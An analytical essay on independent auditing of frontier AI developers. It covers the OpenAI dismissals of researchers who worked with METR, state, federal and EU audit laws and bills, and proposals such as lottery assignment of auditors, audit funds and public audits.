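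Those three had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The team was short of people and time, and more independence wouldn't have solved that. A company that wanted to appear open could exploit this by giving a small team far more documents than it could read.

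### Staff who talk to assessors

Employees can make up for some of the access a company withholds from assessors, but not if they are afraid to speak. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in early October 2026 therefore matters to anyone who reads an assessment of the company.

OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason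 was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with such groups. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October, the three urged the company to keep its promise on outside evaluators and said the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

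OpenAI, however, says that an investigation found the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also told the Wall Street Journal the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to third-party evaluators.

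The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have legal reasons for not describing what they did. But OpenAI has published no specific allegation that the researchers could answer, and Korbak's job required him to share sensitive material with METR. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its relationship with METR, but that has not happened, and the two signed a further agreement in November.

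An engineer who believes that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR will say less to Apollo, even if she is mistaken. An assessor might then meet everyone on its list and honestly report that no one had raised a concern. In the earlier figures, frightened staff would increase the share of inadequate companies that pass, even if the assessor were no less honest.

METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Developers could also give each contact person written rules on what to share, and tell the assessor and the board whenever that person leaves or loses the role. The written rules would also protect the company, because it could cite the rule an employee had broken.

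Apollo's need for attestation could also expose its sources. If it has spoken to only five authorised people about a test result and then asks for confirmation of what one of them said, OpenAI may be able to work out who said it. Apollo could make this harder by asking for many confirmations at once, including some for facts it had already found in the records.

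## Laws and funding schemes that reduce dependence

Only a contract governs OpenAI's relationship with Apollo, and OpenAI had to agree to every term, so it can refuse to confirm what an engineer told Apollo. Laws and new funding sources could take some of that control away from developers. A developer can influence whether an audit happens (consent), who does it (choice), who pays for it (payment), what the auditor sees (access) and what readers see (publication). A law or funding scheme removes one of these influences if the developer no longer decides that matter.

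### Compulsory audits in Illinois

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

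From 1 January 2028, such a developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the act's main section. That section requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models when it releases them, explain any material change to the framework within 30 days, and make no materially false statement about its compliance. The framework must cover ten subjects, including internal governance and the company's own use of its models. But the act sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company that promised only to "consider further measures" could pass the audit.

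The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the act doesn't define a financial interest, limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, or require a cooling-off period for staff. It isn't clear whether free use of models would count as a financial interest. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in credits for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR spent them on a model from the family involved in the attack.

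The auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the act. The developer can ban note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. An AAL-2 audit also needs staff interviews, which the act does not mention. Lawyers may narrow access further. The law firm Cooley suggests that developers preparing for these audits review the role of legal privilege.

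The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework, which is close to assessing who can stop a release. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, on grounds such as trade secrets and public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows.

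State officials receive the redacted copy too, so they can't easily tell whether a redaction was justified. The act also gives the auditor no right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, a right Apollo has under its voluntary agreement with OpenAI. A developer could add that right to the auditor's contract, but it doesn't have to.

The fines are small for companies of this size. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. A company with something to hide might prefer to pay the fine, although skipping a compulsory audit would attract attention.

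A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same fines, so an audit finding can have legal consequences. This might make developers take audits more seriously, but it also gives them another reason to want a lenient auditor and a framework that promises little.

### Rules for auditors in California

California regulated auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two acts, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026, according to CIO Dive.

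The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Verifiers may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether a verifier depends on the company operationally. METR's embedded team at Anthropic might have trouble meeting this criterion, since it works in Anthropic's offices and on its computers.

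AB 1405 has more detailed rules. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so a review of whether they follow it would probably count.

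A registered auditor can't audit a system that it designed or operated, and can't assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Staff may not negotiate for a job with the company while they are working on its audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, but the final act lets them accept an offer the day after it ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

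The auditor must describe any material gaps in its access, which the Illinois act doesn't expressly require. But the report goes to the audited company, and the act doesn't require the company to publish it.

New York requires even less from auditors and developers. Its RAISE Act, as finally amended, shares most of its definitions and thresholds with the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act requires large developers to have a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Cooley notes that neither this act nor California's earlier transparency law requires an audit. The disclosures required by the two laws will mainly help raters.

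### The European code, the federal bill and the White House accord

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test their most powerful models. They can skip this for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early for qualified evaluators and find none. If they find none, they must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

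The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also fail to find one because it offered terms that no good evaluator would accept. The duty covers tests of models, so a company could meet it without anyone examining its board.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. It covers one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they had already released, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

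The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly compliance audit of any frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It could cover a well-funded start-up with few customers that the Illinois law would exempt. The terms resemble those in Illinois, except that the auditor would also have access to staff and systems. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that delayed its audit by 30 days could owe $30 million.

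Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and governance were adequate, so a developer couldn't pass by promising little. It would report at least every six months and disclose any material limits on its access. Officials and the developer would receive each report at the same time, so the developer would have less opportunity to negotiate softer wording before officials saw it.

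Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might therefore have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, which isn't a purely technical question.

The bill's supporters say it would set a single national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Capitol Releases. Illinois has prepared for such a law. Its act lets developers comply by meeting federal requirements that are at least equivalent, including independent audits.

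The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and much vaguer. Because it accepts either an auditor or an evaluator, a company could meet its pledge with narrow tests of one model and leave its governance unexamined.

| Scheme | Consent | Choice | Payment | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Cut from 2028 | Not cut | Not cut, but no pay by result | Partly cut: necessary materials | Partly cut: the developer must publish, but makes the redactions |
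| California SB 813 | Not cut | Not cut | Not cut, but no pay by result | Not cut | Not cut |
| California AB 1405 | Not cut | Partly cut: registered auditors only | Not cut | Not cut, but the auditor must report gaps | Not cut |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit duty | – | – | – | – |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly cut: signatories only, with exceptions | Not cut | Not cut | Partly cut | Not cut |
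| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | Cut | Not cut | Not cut, but no pay by result | Mostly cut: materials, staff and systems | Partly cut, as in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (bill) | Cut | Partly cut: licensed verifiers only | Not clearly cut | Mostly cut | Partly cut: officials get the report directly |
| White House accord | Not cut | Not cut | Not cut | Not cut | Not cut |

### Ways to cut the remaining ties

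None of these schemes takes the final choice of auditor away from the developer. A public body could assign auditors instead, on merit or by lot. Suppose four auditors are qualified and one is lenient. A developer that knows which one is lenient will hire it every time, while a lottery would pick it only a quarter of the time. If the developer could reject one auditor without giving a reason, it would probably reject the strictest, and its chance of getting the lenient one would rise to a third. Developers should be able to object to a real conflict of interest, such as an auditor who also works for a competitor, but the public body should decide whether the objection is valid.

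A fund raised by a levy on developers could pay for audits. Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the state's cost of administering its act, and New York has similar charges. Neither levy pays for audits, but a legislature could extend it. If 12 developers each needed a $1 million audit, and back-checks cost another $3 million, the fund would need $15 million a year, or $1.25 million per developer if split equally. Charging in proportion to revenue would be fairer. The fund could also buy computing for assessors, so that they wouldn't depend on a company's free credits when investigating its agents.

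As the experiment in Gujarat suggests, a common fund would probably achieve little if developers still chose the auditors. Developers could also regain control collectively if they held most of the seats on the fund's board.

Insurers might pay for audits because they lose money when a client causes harm. An insurer wants to know whether the developer's release committee works, and it could refuse cover or charge more if the developer withheld records. But a developer can look for a lenient insurer, or go uninsured unless the law requires cover. Insurers have little reason to worry about losses above a policy's limit. If a policy pays at most $200 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one. Insurance is therefore more promising for common, moderate harms than for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are mainly about. Insurers also have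 no obvious reason to publish the audits.

Someone should check auditors' work, whoever pays them. Under AB 1405, members of the public can report misconduct, and California's agency can investigate and remove an auditor from the register. But the act relies on complaints. A company that receives a flattering report has no reason to complain, and outsiders may never see the report. Complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own employees, whom the act protects if they report their firm. Routine inspections, like those of the US accounting board, would be better at finding lenient audits. The FRONTIER Act would at least give officials a steady supply of verifiers' reports to compare.

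A law could also discourage developers from refusing access by requiring the auditor to record a failure on any question for which the developer withheld the evidence. Suppose, as before, that 60 per cent of companies are adequate. Suppose also that 10 per cent of adequate companies would withhold a certain record for good reasons, and that 50 per cent of inadequate ones would withhold it. Out of 1,000 companies, 60 adequate and 200 inadequate ones would refuse. About 77 per cent of the resulting failures would go to inadequate companies and 23 per cent to adequate ones.

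This error rate is too high to justify an automatic failure, but low enough to justify a presumption of failure that the company could rebut. The company could show the disputed record to a government official with security clearance, who would confirm whether it supported the company's claim. If the company refused that as well, the failure would stand. None of the laws and bills in the table has such a rule, but AB 1405 requires disclosure of gaps in access, which would be a necessary first step.

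Staff need protection too, especially after OpenAI dismissed researchers who had worked with METR. The Illinois act protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to share its reports with directors every quarter. But the protected recipients don't include the company's statutory auditor, so an engineer who tells the auditor that her company skipped a test may not have the protection she would have if she told the attorney general. Adding the auditor would be a simple amendment, and it needn't endanger trade secrets, because the act already allows developers to bind auditors to confidentiality.

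### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

California's SB 813 and the federal bill both draw on the idea that private verifiers should assess developers under government supervision. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version of this idea in 2023. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, promotes a similar plan, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the California bill.

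Scholl, who opposes the idea, describes how it would work. The government would decide which outcomes are safe enough and license private organisations to check for them. Developers would join voluntarily and get partial protection from lawsuits in return. A verifier that let dangerous systems through could lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers could impose meaningful penalties on developers, but Fathom's plan does not give them this power.

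Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that private verification would separate technical facts from political choices, with elected officials deciding how much risk to accept and specialists measuring it. Private verifiers can also hire more flexibly than a government department, and competition should encourage them to invent better tests. These advantages matter because this year's tests may be useless next year, though Clark works for a company that such a scheme would cover.

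Scholl doubts that the facts would stay separate from politics, citing vaccines, which are still politically contested even though their safety is well established. His more serious objection is that if developers choose their verifiers, the verifiers will compete to be quick and cheap, and will do only what the government requires. The buyer of a building wants a strict fire inspection because the buyer could be hurt in a fire, but a company that buys an AI system may not care much about a strict verifier if other people would suffer most of the harm.

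The first versions of California's bill made certification a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. A later version only presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to disprove. Under the final act, a court may consider an audit as evidence but can't treat it as conclusive. This change removes a strong reason for developers to shop for an easy certificate. Legal privileges for AAA bonds may have worsened similar shopping in credit rating. The change also removes the main reason to hire a verifier, so demand will have to come from customers, insurers or other laws. For example, a developer that needs an audit in Illinois might hire a verifier that California has designated.

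Supporters of private verifiers could reply to Scholl that the threat of losing a licence should prevent the worst leniency. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified lacked adequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

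This would make it risky for a verifier to overlook a weakness, which is the pressure Scholl thinks is missing. But it might also lead verifiers to list every conceivable weakness, because a warning protects them even if nobody acts on it. The government would also have to discover that the safeguards were inadequate, possibly without a disaster to reveal it.

An earlier version of SB 813 included another partial way to reduce dependence. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have created minimum standards for legal compliance and separate, advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded them. A careful developer could then have shown that it did more than the law required, and good verifiers could have competed to test for the advanced standard. The final act doesn't include the two sets of standards.

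Scholl also rejects random assignment for this scheme, because a verifier that gets its work by lottery has no competitive reason to improve. A weighted lottery would largely solve this problem. Suppose back-checks rank four verifiers by accuracy, and the best gets 40 per cent of the assignments, the next two 25 per cent each, and the worst 10 per cent. A verifier that rose from last place to first would quadruple its work without having to please any developer. Verifiers would be hard to rank on questions of judgement, so the weights should depend mainly on factual findings that a second team could check.

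The shortage of auditors is a more practical problem. The FRONTIER Act allows for it by delaying the duty to hire a licensed verifier until a year after the first one has room for a client. But a single licensed verifier would be enough to start that year, and it couldn't serve every very large developer or give them a choice of verifier.

Registration fees could make the shortage of auditors worse. A California state agency estimated in 2025 that a register of auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 20 auditors had to cover the full cost, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which would be easy for a Big Four firm but difficult for a small non-profit. The estimate concerns an earlier version of the bill. The final act allows fees below the full cost, and the state should set them there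 because specialists are the auditors it most needs to keep.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. Laura Bennett, who testified for the Chamber, said that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. Her concern is reasonable, because readers may take an auditor's registration number as proof of quality. The final act requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But waiting for complete standards would leave developers free to hire anyone, and auditors are likely to learn what the standards should be partly by doing audits.

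Scholl is right that licensing alone won't stop developers from choosing lenient verifiers. His objection applies even more strongly to the Illinois law, which lets developers choose their auditors and doesn't require the auditors to be licensed. The objection is much weaker against a scheme that licenses verifiers and assigns them to developers.

### Audits by government

A government could avoid the market for verifiers by doing the audits itself. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring the US Department of Energy to test powerful models before they go on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In the European Union, the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to fine a developer that refuses access. Both approaches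 end assessors' dependence on the developer for consent, selection and payment, but only for tests of models.

Stein and colleagues propose a three-step test for choosing between public and private auditors, based on industry conditions, the demand for auditing and the type of audit. Public auditors become more suitable when the risks are severe and uncertain, the harm falls on outsiders, the evidence is sensitive, and claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors are more suitable when many companies need audits and the auditors have to expand quickly.

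One example is the cybersecurity of nuclear power stations, where public bodies judge the audit results and oversee the auditors because an accident could be catastrophic and the information is sensitive. The power companies' own staff help collect the evidence. Public bodies can't expand quickly, but this matters less because there are few companies to audit.

A release decision at an AI developer resembles this case in most respects. Outsiders would suffer much of the harm, the risks are uncertain, and only a handful of companies are large enough to matter. Yet Stein and colleagues recommend private auditors under public oversight for governance, partly because such audits are well established in other industries. Their reasoning gives some support to a larger public role, since the small number of developers makes the work manageable. A private auditor could collect the evidence, and an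 official could at least judge it on the most important questions, such as whether anyone can veto a release.

Moving audits into government wouldn't solve the shortage of experts. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for all its work on advanced AI. Governments would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts as developers and private assessors do, usually at lower salaries. However, a public body with a secure budget could train people who had never worked in AI.

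Developers can also capture a public body. Its staff may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry, and it may rely on developers for technical advice. SB 813, for example, requires California's agency to set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The agency needs their knowledge. Including competitors may limit what any one company can gain, but all of them would benefit from weak standards.

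Overseers of private auditors are also at risk when their inspectors leave to join the firms they inspect. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly because it had hired former staff of the US accounting board and used confidential information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect. Requiring inspectors to wait before joining firms they had inspected would have made this harder, and AI overseers should have such a rule from the start.

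A captured government may be worse than a captured private auditor, because no rival can take its place and its approval carries more authority. Dividing the work would reduce the damage. One public body could assign private auditors, another could inspect a sample of their work, and the auditors could publish their findings without either body's permission. A developer would then have to influence all three to be sure of a favourable report.
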